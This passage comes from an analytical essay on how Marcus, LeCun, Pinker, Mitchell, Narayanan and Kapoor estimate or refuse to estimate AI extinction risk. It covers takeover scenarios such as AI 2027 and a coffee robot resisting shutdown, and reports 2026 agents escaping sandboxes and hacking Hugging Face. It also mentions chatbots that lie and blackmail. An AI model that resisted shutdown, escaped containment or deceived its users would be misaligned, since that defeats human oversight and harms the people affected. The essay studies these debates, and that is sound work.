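This reading creates a difficulty for Marcus, though, because it makes his extinction estimate depend on the share of catastrophes he expects to leave no survivors. Suppose that "likely" meant 50 percent and "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.1 percent. In May, he would have expected 1 catastrophe in 500 to end in extinction. To reach 3 percent in July, he would have had to expect at least 15 in 500 to do so, even if he had become certain that a catastrophe was coming. If "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.5 percent instead, the share would still have had to at least triple.

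So most of the rise must reflect a belief that disasters are deadlier than he had thought. Yet most of his evidence was about whether a disaster would happen. An AI company that can't control its chatbot makes accidents more likely, but it doesn't make an accident more likely to kill people on remote islands.

Two parts of the essay could fill the gap. One is the point about leverage over governments, since a disaster that nobody can stop will kill more people. The other is Marcus's statement that Musk aspired to build tens of billions of robots, far outnumbering people, and to put his AI into them. Badly controlled robots all over the world might kill people who would survive a pandemic or a war. But Marcus put the chance of a billion robots by the end of the decade at "near zero", and not much higher for the decade after, so either he was thinking well beyond 2040 or the robots contributed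 very little to his 3 percent.

### Why only 3 percent?

Marcus called his scenario nowhere near a certainty and said he was "still betting on Team Human". His reasons included human diversity, the lack of robots, Musk's shrinking political capital and the fact that Grok was a long way from AGI. He also thought there was still time to prepare. He said that somebody might sensibly decide to keep LLMs out of military systems, researchers might find better approaches to alignment, and Musk might become as worried as he used to be.

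Human diversity should remain a reason for optimism for a very long time, but most of Marcus's other reasons could stop applying, because lost political influence can return and AI systems improve. If he meant these reasons seriously, his estimate should change as they do, and it would be reasonable to ask him for a new one every year or so.

He also remarked that Grok was "hardly smart enough to map out an effective world domination". This fits poorly with his list, on which a system with enough power could do the damage without being very smart. Perhaps he meant that low intelligence rules out one route to doom but not others. But the remark points to a weakness in his view that power matters more than intelligence. A stupid system with access to the wrong controls could start a disaster, but killing everyone would probably require persisting against people who hide, adapt and fight back,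 and it's hard to see how a system could do that without being very capable.

Marcus observed that his figure was still lower than those of most people in the industry. Musk, whose conduct led Marcus to raise his estimate to 3 percent, has put the risk as high as 20 percent, according to Axios.

### Not a conversion

Marcus raised his figure in the July essay, within two months of debating Shapira, but he hadn't accepted the usual argument for doom. In that argument, people build a superintelligence whose aims differ from theirs and which is able to take control to pursue them. People then die because they are in its way or because it uses what they need to live.

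In Marcus's scenario, most of the power and recklessness come from a human. He ended by worrying that some exceptionally powerful person, "Elon or otherwise", could accidentally launch an AI that does great harm "deliberately or otherwise". The second phrase shows that Marcus had not ruled out an AI that intends harm, though the rest of his scenario doesn't depend on one.

Marcus could raise his estimate and remain just as sceptical about LLMs because he thought the flaws that keep them from becoming AGI also make them hard to control. Seeing them fail could therefore make him more worried. He thought that trying to align a system through its training data alone was "a mess", and that alignment couldn't work without systems able to represent and reason about moral principles.

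His remedies were different too. He called for liability, auditing, malpractice standards and international treaties, and he cited Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who wanted to go beyond voluntary safety standards. These measures would restrain companies and their owners, and most would be worth having even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

Marcus quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known proponent of the usual argument for extinction risk, who had written that the AI industry was decades away from the professionalism of the Chernobyl control room on the night of the explosion. Marcus accepted Yudkowsky's low opinion of the industry's safety practices but not his account of how AI would end the world.

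### "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Marcus reviewed it for the Times Literary Supplement. He introduced the review to his own readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, noting that the physicist Max Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade while the New York Times had likened it to Scientology. Marcus placed the truth "somewhere in between" and advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

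A year later Marcus said he had found much to like in the book as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but had found its account of how AI might extinguish humanity weak and unconvincing. This largely fits the July essay, since someone whose estimate is 3 percent should want people to take the risk seriously and should also think that a book with "everyone dies" in its title claims far too much.

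In December 2025 he spoke about AGI at Axios' AI+ Summit and again emphasised control. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* quotes him saying "you can't really align them". He said that LLMs hallucinate even when told not to, and that they harm humans even when told not to, "or at least potentially". He called them a dress rehearsal because they aren't AGI but let people think about what a world with AGI would be like. He evidently still expected AGI to arrive some day, by some other route, and he wanted a much stronger solution to alignment before it did.

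### The posts of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted Marcus to write about extinction again. In his first reaction, on 9 September, Marcus (2026, *Two dire warnings*) disagreed with Coxon "around timing" and thought he was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon. But he called Coxon's thread a disconcerting and plausible firsthand view of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories.

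Marcus had called plausible Coxon's account of how people at the laboratories think. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, misread this as saying that the warning itself was too alarmist about time horizons "but not implausible". One can believe that Anthropic's staff sincerely fear extinction and still think their fear is mistaken.

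The next day Marcus made the difference explicit in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He defended Coxon against attacks on his character and accepted that Coxon's testimony about the companies was valuable. But he saw less reason to think that people at these companies understood how the world works outside their technical field.

In arguing against the forecast, Marcus said he didn't believe that machines were trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He also didn't believe that they were superintelligent yet, though he presumed they would be eventually. Even if both were true and nobody could unplug the machines, he argued, somebody would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence lead to the complete annihilation of the species, and he had never seen anyone do so with nuance. He thought the people who predict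 doom underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, although they are in effect predicting a war between humans and machines.

By his own wording, the first two of these doubts hold only for a limited time. But if the last is a good objection to extinction by 2030, it is also an objection to extinction by 2080, and after superintelligence arrives, the case against extinction would rest almost entirely on it.

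The usual reply is that you can be sure of losing to a much better chess player without knowing which moves will beat you. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a detailed scenario, but it doesn't show that humanity would die out, because the winner of a war can leave survivors. Defenders of the forecast need a further argument that the machines would try to kill everyone, or would make the planet uninhabitable while doing something else.

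Marcus told readers that they didn't need to worry about that particular scenario, but he doesn't appear to have replaced his 3 percent estimate with another number.

### The autumn of 2026

For the rest of the autumn he mostly wrote and spoke about other dangers. On 5 October, Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus had warned on Fox Business that people would die because of AI, and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough. This warning could refer to any number of deaths, so it has no bearing on his p(doom).

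Two days later he responded to a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased OpenAI model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, that wouldn't generalise beyond mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. One of his reasons for calm in September had been that machines weren't yet superintelligent, so it matters for his estimates that by October he left open the possibility that a laboratory had just moved closer to AGI.

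On 24 October, in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed harms including fake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some people were calling "Black October". He thought one could easily argue that generative AI had been a net detriment to society, but he didn't mention extinction. In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the technology was too expensive and too unreliable to earn the profits that investors expected.

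### Does 2026 reverse 2025?

| | July 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Doom, most naturally extinction | Death of every human |
| Period | None given | By 2030 |
| Danger discussed | A reckless, powerful person with poorly controlled AI | Superintelligent machines at war with humans |
| Answer | "maybe 3%" | No need to worry |

The two statements can both be true, mainly because they cover different periods. The title of the September post rules out extinction by 2030 from any kind of AI disaster, including one that a reckless owner sets off. The post's argument is narrower and addresses machines that want to take over. Someone could accept all of that argument and still worry about the July 2025 scenario.

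In 2023 Marcus had defined p(doom) over roughly the next hundred years. If he still had that period in mind, and the 3 percent were spread evenly across it, the risk in the four years or so left before 2030 would be about 0.12 percent. With 8 billion people, that is nearly 10 million expected deaths, more than the toll he gave for Covid. Hardly anyone would tell the public not to worry about a risk that large. To be consistent in spirit as well as in logic, he has to put much less of the risk before 2030 than an even spread would.

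He had some grounds for doing so. In July 2025 he thought the robots were decades off and that Grok was nowhere near AGI, which both suggest that the danger is distant. But other parts of the same essay suggest that it is closer. He wrote that the dangerous person already existed, and he blamed "the current anti-regulatory regime". Musk was 54 at the time. A risk that depends on one man's power and one government's policy should fall mostly within the next few decades, unless similar people keep replacing him.

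In 2026 Marcus faulted Coxon, Yudkowsky and Soares for not explaining how the last humans would die, but his own 2025 essay lists eleven ingredients and doesn't explain it either. He could answer that 3 percent is a modest allowance for routes nobody has thought of, whereas they claim to know that doom is likely or near. That's a reasonable answer, but it means the missing explanation can justify a low estimate but not calling the whole idea a fantasy.

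In the subtitle of the September post, he nevertheless complained about a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", though his 3 percent estimate amounts to a chance of about 1 in 33. His tone had changed, and his targets had shifted from Musk and xAI to OpenAI, Anthropic and the people warning about them, but he was still concerned about power. In the same post he called the growing concentration of power in the AI companies highly dangerous in itself, which is close to what had frightened him about Musk.

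## LeCun and Pinker: extinction risk near zero throughout

Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker share many of Marcus's doubts about large language models, but unlike him, they have not raised their estimates of extinction risk. Both dismissed the risk years before ChatGPT and were still dismissing it in the autumn of 2026. They have rarely used numbers, so a reader has to infer their estimates from their comparisons, mockery and arguments.

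### LeCun's statements since 2023

In a 2019 Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave people a drive to dominate one another, and that a machine would have such a drive only if somebody built it in.

LeCun has repeated versions of this since chatbots brought the question to a wide public. He argued about it on Twitter in the spring of 2023. That June he spoke at a press event in Paris, which Taylor (2023) reported for Fortune in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He spoke to the Financial Times in October 2023 and to the Wall Street Journal a year later. In October 2026 he gave Fortune an interview, which is the subject of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Eleven days after it appeared he was in Seoul, where 박 (2026) covered his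 remarks in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

Two of LeCun's well-known comparisons are harder to date. By 2024, PauseAI's list of p(doom) estimates included his comparison with an asteroid. In September 2026, Axios printed his comparison with nuclear war without saying when or where he had made it.

| Date | What LeCun said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | The idea that AI will inevitably want to take over is "preposterous" | Dismissal |
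| June 2023 | A grave threat to humanity is "preposterously ridiculous" | Dismissal |
| October 2023 | "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate" | Argument |
| By 2024 | Less likely than an asteroid; PauseAI lists him at under 0.01% | Comparison, with a figure |
| October 2024 | The threat to humanity is "complete B.S." | Dismissal |
| Printed September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Comparison |
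| 1 October 2026 | Not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity | Attitude |
| 12 October 2026 | AI taking over the world is science fiction | Dismissal |

The 0.01 percent figure in PauseAI's list looks like a rough translation of LeCun's asteroid comparison, but it fits only some asteroids. A ten-kilometre asteroid, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in a million, a hundred times smaller than 0.01 percent. A one-kilometre asteroid, which could ruin harvests around the world but would probably leave survivors, hits about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 0.02 percent per century. If LeCun meant an asteroid that kills everybody, his comparison implies the much lower figure of about 1 in a million.

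The comparison with nuclear war allows a much higher probability than the one with asteroids. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a million for asteroids and comets. LeCun may instead have meant a war that kills hundreds of millions of people but not everyone. The nuclear experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a median of 8 percent for a nuclear catastrophe on roughly that scale by 2100. Someone who calls AI doom "a lot less likely" than that could mean 1 percent. A chart of the two remarks might show LeCun's estimate growing a thousandfold or more, although he may have believed the same thing both times.

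The Fortune headline is also misleading because it applies LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to extinction. In the article, the phrase refers to a recent string of incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the article, he isn't worried "at all" about extinction either, so the error makes little difference there, but it hides what he thinks about smaller accidents.

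LeCun's estimate of extinction risk has not visibly changed. His language makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because a person could call the idea ridiculous whether they put the risk at 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000.

### Why LeCun expects people to stay in control

LeCun first questions whether AI would want to take over. In a post in the summer of 2023, he pointed out that baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate, while orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, don't. He added that the people who want power are seldom the most intelligent, and that politicians often have smarter staff, most of whom have no wish to take over. He thought people would design AI to be like these staff and would keep setting the agenda themselves.

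In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he also described how one might build it. One part of the system, the world model, predicts what would happen after each possible action. Another part scores the predicted outcomes, and the system searches for the actions with the best scores. Engineers would fix some of the scoring rules by hand, so that training couldn't change them. A kitchen robot holding a knife, for example, could have a rule that gives a very bad score to swinging its arm when a person is near. LeCun calls such rules guardrails, and the system checks each plan against them before it acts. An LLM has no comparable step, because it produces one word after another from patterns it learned in training. In March 2023 LeCun told an audience at New York University that such models are "not controllable".

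LeCun also thinks there is plenty of time. In May 2024 he wrote that people should have a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they worry about how to control AI much smarter than themselves. According to 박, he said in Seoul in 2026 that AI still mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He expected progress to come gradually and in many fields, so he thought no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule over everyone.

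His last argument is from engineering. Taylor recounts that he said in Paris that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. He said AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't ..."

These arguments don't all address the same part of the risk estimate. LeCun told the Paris audience there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people. A low estimate of extinction risk over a century therefore has to rest on a belief that superintelligence is extremely unlikely to cause extinction, not on doubt that it will arrive. His doubts about LLMs still matter here, though less obviously than in Marcus's case. He says LLMs lack the guardrails that would make a superhuman system safe, so his main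 reason for confidence would disappear if LLMs became superhuman before his kind of design did.

### Marcus's charge of circularity

Marcus attacked LeCun's post in his 2023 essay on p(doom). He accepted that the smartest don't always win, but found no support in the post for LeCun's conclusion that humans will always set the agenda, except the assumption that people will build AI that lets them. Marcus wrote that everybody wants a brilliant assistant with no ambitions, but that the question is whether anyone can make one, and LeCun gave no hint of how. He added that Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, couldn't even make LLMs that didn't hallucinate, and he doubted that it would choose a safer product over a more profitable one.

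The objection works against the post but less well against LeCun's writing as a whole, because his best answer was already public. In 2019 he had argued on Facebook with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Russell said that even without a survival instinct or a desire for power, the robot would have a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. LeCun answered that the robot's reason to survive ends once the coffee has arrived. He thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.

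Together with the 2022 design, this is a proposal for keeping control that engineers could test on weak systems before they build strong ones. LeCun therefore offers some support for his conclusion, but he assumes that engineers can write down the right costs and that everyone who builds a superhuman system will bother to.

The first assumption looks reasonable for a robot with a knife, where harm is immediate and easy to define. It looks much harder to justify for a system that runs a company or plans a research programme, because its actions can have effects for years and it can predict harm only as well as its world model allows. A system that searches for the plan that scores best on its objective will also tend to find plans whose harm its designers forgot to account for.

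LeCun's own description of the industry casts doubt on the second assumption. He told Forlini that the agents that escaped in 2026 did exactly what people had asked of them, in sandboxes (closed-off test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He meant this as reassurance, since better engineering would have prevented the incidents. But in 2023 he had told people to trust experts to keep AI safe. If some of the best-funded laboratories in the world can't build a decent sandbox, it's hard to be sure that they will recognise an unsafe system and decline to build it.

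The history of jets has the same problem. In 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in service, broke up in the air within three months of each other because of metal fatigue, killing 56 people. Investigators found the cause, and later designs avoided it. Aviation became safe partly because people could study each disaster afterwards and because no single crash could kill everyone. The analogy therefore depends on LeCun's belief in gradual progress, which lets him expect AI's early accidents to be small and instructive. He may be right, but unless he is more than 99.99 percent sure of this or thinks people would survive if he were wrong, the chance of error here is enough to put the risk well above that of a giant asteroid.

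### Pinker from 2018 to 2023

According to Marcus, Pinker endorsed LeCun's post, and much of the two men's reasoning overlaps. Pinker had made his argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress with a chapter on existential threats. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and doesn't determine what the end is. In his view, people imagine a ruthless machine because the intelligent creatures they know best evolved by competing with one another.

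He also thought that stories like the paper clip machine were self-refuting. They require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. They also require an AI clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to see what its makers meant. His point about the engineers is fair against the cruder stories, but his point about the AI confuses understanding an instruction with caring about it. A tax lawyer may know what a law was meant to do and still look for a way round it.

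Pinker already separated AI safety from doom in this book. He agreed with Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means. On this view, safety is an ordinary part of making AI, and developers can test and adjust their systems as they go without a theory of how the world ends.

Pinker thought that talk of doom was itself harmful, though such harm has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. *A Detailed Critique of One Section* quotes his complaint that few writers consider the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom". He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim that they should concentrate on themselves and those they loved. The critique replies that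 some writers on these risks had considered such effects and stressed reasons for hope. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) objects more simply that a small number of people working on alignment can hardly be a serious problem.

In 2022 Pinker debated the future of language models with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In his introduction to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson wrote that Pinker and Marcus were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Pinker again mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers on the Alignment Forum's copy of the debate complained that he seemed not to know about instrumental convergence. Their complaint was fair, because Russell's coffee robot example doesn't assume any desire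 to dominate.

By March 2023 Pinker was harsher. In a statement that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on his blog as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of the threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, real AI and the history of technology. He accused participants of starting with a couple of assumptions and then adding one dubious assumption after another. Long chains of reasoning do deserve suspicion because their uncertainties multiply, but the resulting probability isn't necessarily close to zero. If each of the five steps in Marcus's market story had a 50 percent chance, the whole story would have a chance of about 3 percent. To justify "preposterous", Pinker needs at least one step to be close to impossible.

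### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September 2026, after a series of Pinker's posts annoyed him. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast in which a superintelligent AI eventually exterminates humanity. By Pinker's account, Alexander has put the probability that AI wipes out humans at between one in five and one in three, which is at least 2,000 times the figure PauseAI lists for LeCun.

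Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers, and said that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He apologised for any offence but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the paper clip machine. By saying "most", he allows that a few scenarios may not be preposterous, which LeCun usually doesn't. According to the letter's subtitle, the dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive.

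Pinker opened by arguing that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others. He argues that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so it can't become omniscient just by thinking.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that his case needs no such theory. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason for it to do so just below the human level. He also cited research showing that primates, birds and rats that do well on one mental task tend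 to do well on others. The same seems to be true across generations of AI. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

Then he turned to Pinker's record. In 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to get them right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 then added the trophies correctly, and by 2026 its successors were solving famous mathematics problems.

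This is a strong reply to Pinker's claim about intelligence, and his poor predictions are a good reason to discount his views on what AI won't be able to do. But it supports only the prospect of machines smarter than people, which LeCun has accepted since 2023, and he still isn't worried. Alexander's argument for extinction also requires that the machines have goals incompatible with human survival and be able to achieve them.

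Pinker replied on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with the passage from *AI 2027* in which humanity dies. The AI first covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Pinker presents this as self-evidently absurd. However, the passage does explain how the last people would die, which Marcus had found missing. A reader can find the story very improbable, as almost any detailed story about 2030 must be, without thinking that its central idea is confused.

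He also jokes that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was only about six weeks away. This isn't quite fair, because 2027 was their most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the passage he quotes dates the killing to 2030.

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to each side in Rand's voice, includes both writers' answers on motive and means. On motive, Alexander believes that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. Developers reward a system for what it does, and a system that earns high marks may have learned to pursue the marks themselves, or something else that accompanied them in training. This is the best objection in the exchange, and it applies to LeCun as much as to Pinker. Both have shown that intelligence needn't bring a drive to dominate, but that doesn't show that developers can choose which goals a system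 acquires.

On the question of means, Pinker replies that machines rely on chips and electricity that humans supply, which he regards as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand that control over to the machines. The machines' dependence on humans protects people only while they still run the mines and power stations, and in *AI 2027* the AI waits until it no longer needs them. The dependence does give people time, and factories that work without people would be a fairly visible warning sign.

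Pinker dismissed Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor make a more developed case against such numbers. But "preposterous" also expresses a mood, and nobody can check it because it doesn't give a number.

### Disasters that leave survivors

Pinker and LeCun differ more on smaller disasters than on extinction. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Pinker's list of safeguards includes liability and payment for harm. The subtitle of his essay refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom", and he puts himself firmly on the side of safety. He doesn't appear to have said how likely he thinks a disaster with mass deaths is, and "dangerous" could cover anything from fraud to a pandemic.

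LeCun has discussed such harms less, and more calmly. He called the rogue agents of 2026 "totally preventable", and in Seoul he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs so that they don't give dangerous answers. That seems to conflict with his earlier view that such models are "not controllable", although he may only have meant that fine-tuning is good enough for systems as limited as today's. He doesn't seem to have given a probability for a non-extinction catastrophe either.

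Their arguments explain some of the difference. Pinker relies heavily on the points that machines have no wish to dominate and that they need humans to supply their electricity. If correct, these points make a takeover less likely, but they don't protect anyone from a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, so Pinker can think extinction absurd and still expect serious harm. LeCun relies more on engineering. If engineers can make AI as reliable as a turbojet, they will prevent small disasters as well as large ones, though his analogy allows for a few accidents along the way.

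We therefore can't infer either man's estimate for catastrophe from his low estimate for extinction. The best clue to Pinker's is a bet on a different risk. In 2017 he bet the astronomer Martin Rees $400 that no single act of bioterrorism or laboratory accident would cause a million casualties by the end of 2020. That is far fewer than the 80 million deaths in Marcus's definition of a catastrophe, so Pinker was evidently optimistic about much smaller disasters too, at least over a few years. People still dispute who won, because they disagree about whether Covid escaped from a laboratory.

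## Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor: the case against giving a number

LeCun and Pinker answer the question of how likely AI is to kill everyone, though usually with a dismissive adjective. Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the question. Mitchell thinks the people who raise it are mostly speculating. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can in principle put a probability on such an event, but think nobody's estimate is good enough for a government to act on.

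### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Mitchell and LeCun argued in Toronto against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it. Mitchell had opposed this view before. Her own list of essays includes "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'", published in the New York Times in 2019, and in February 2021 she debated Stuart Russell on a nearly identical motion (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

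Mitchell explained her case to The Hub, a Canadian news site, just before the debate. She said present systems are tools that people use and have no desires or agency of their own. AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but she didn't think any of these harms "rise to the level of existential". The only route to extinction she found plausible was misuse by bad actors, but she doubted that AI would give people a uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity, because an attack would have to get through so many layers of institutions and technology.

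Mitchell also complained about exaggerated reporting. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a captcha and lied to them. She investigated and found that GPT-4 couldn't use the web, and that a person had guided it with prompts, suggested hiring a worker and typed everything in. Marcus had relied on the same story in March to show what a criminal might do with an LLM. Mitchell's correction makes the story much weaker as evidence that AI will deceive people on its own initiative. It weakens Marcus's point less, since a criminal could guide the model in the same way.

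Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64 to 36, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) credits Mitchell and LeCun with a 3-point win. The result is weak evidence about who argued better. According to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. Nobody outside Munk Debates knows how many people replied. If 1,000 did, and they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 3 points, as large as the swing itself.

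Munk Debates (2023) reported in a news item that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from a swing of 3 points. If 10 percent had switched to opposing the motion and 7 percent to supporting it, the swing would have been the same, but 17 percent would have changed their minds.

### Denial, a tiny number or "unknowable"?

Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, made a table of the speakers' views and entered Mitchell's probability of existential risk as "Negligible". That was his reading of her, so it shouldn't be listed as her p(doom) estimate. A commenter on his post wrote that she refused to give a number, but thought it obvious that hers would be even lower than LeCun's. The table also originally gave Bengio a 10 to 50 percent probability of existential risk, until Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI.

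Mitchell, speaking to The Hub, denied the risk for the near future but called it unknowable for the far future. She said there was no way she could answer if someone asked her what AI would be like in 500 years. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, similarly reports that she rejected any existential risk in the foreseeable future but never said how many years that was.

Mitchell puts the chance of extinction in the foreseeable future at roughly zero but declines to estimate the chance for later in the century, so she hasn't committed herself to a low figure for extinction by 2100. She sometimes went further. When the interviewer described a world in which machines take over all the decisions, she answered, without giving a time limit, that "it's not going to be a post-human world". But her reason was that she saw no evidence of AI becoming capable and autonomous enough "in any near future",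 which supports only a claim about the near future.

The motion had no time limit either. If the far future is unknowable, that is an equally good reason to doubt the motion and its negation.

Byrnes challenges Mitchell on how long the foreseeable future is. He agrees that LLMs are a dead end, but points out that researchers are also working on causal reasoning, built-in models of physics and machines that learn through bodies, and that deep learning was itself an obscure corner of the field thirty years ago. He argues that nobody should be 99 percent sure that dangerous AI is more than thirty years away, and that thirty years is well within the range over which governments plan infrastructure and people save for retirement. This seems right, and it is a problem for any sceptic who infers that nothing will get there soon because LLMs won't.

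Mitchell also argued, in both her opening and her closing statement, that talk of existential risk distracts people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes, who puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent within 50 years, replied that this argument assumes the motion is false. If his figure were correct, the subject would deserve attention even if other causes received less.

### Mitchell since the debate

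Mitchell's public position has hardly moved. Her newsletter carried twelve posts between August 2024 and October 2025, most of them about whether machines reason or understand. Only two have titles that suggest danger. One, from July 2025, introduces a column for Science on why chatbots lie, gaslight and blackmail. The other, from September 2025, answers the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of an approaching superintelligence. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports her view that such claims lack scientific evidence. She said training data could explain Friedman's examples, which included an AI that "taught itself" a new language and chatbots with hidden agendas.

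In the summer of 2026 The Yale Review published Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, with the subtitle "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs". In her newsletter post *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, Mitchell says that the journal came up with the title and that hers was "The Nature of AI's Intelligence", so the published wording may not be a sign of growing alarm on her part.

The essay is about the uneven ability of AI systems. In people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar ones, but AI systems can do extremely well and then fail, often without warning. Researchers at Apple took a simple arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of them were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way. Mitchell also asks why models trained at length to refuse dangerous requests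 are so easy to fool into granting them. That question is hard to reconcile with how calm she was in 2023 about bad actors, though she doesn't connect it with extinction.

Mitchell briefly discusses existential threats, and treats concern about them as a consequence of the metaphor people choose for AI. She writes that if people think of AI as a new tool, they might regulate it as they regulate medical devices or car designs. If they think of it as an agent that may "go rogue", they will want more aggressive rules, such as limits on the computing power used for training. She clearly prefers the first metaphor. But the choice of metaphor can't settle whether a system will pursue goals that nobody gave it, because that depends on the system.

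### Three ways to get a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If it acts on a forecast, the forecaster has to be able to explain the forecast. They give the example of announcing an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. People would ask for evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the same rule should apply to AI. They know of three ways to persuade someone who doubts a forecast, and argue that all three fail for AI existential risk.

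**Induction** works from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For extinction through AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The wide range in Freitas Groff's attempt, 5 to 60 percent for AI control of resources, somewhat supports their objection.

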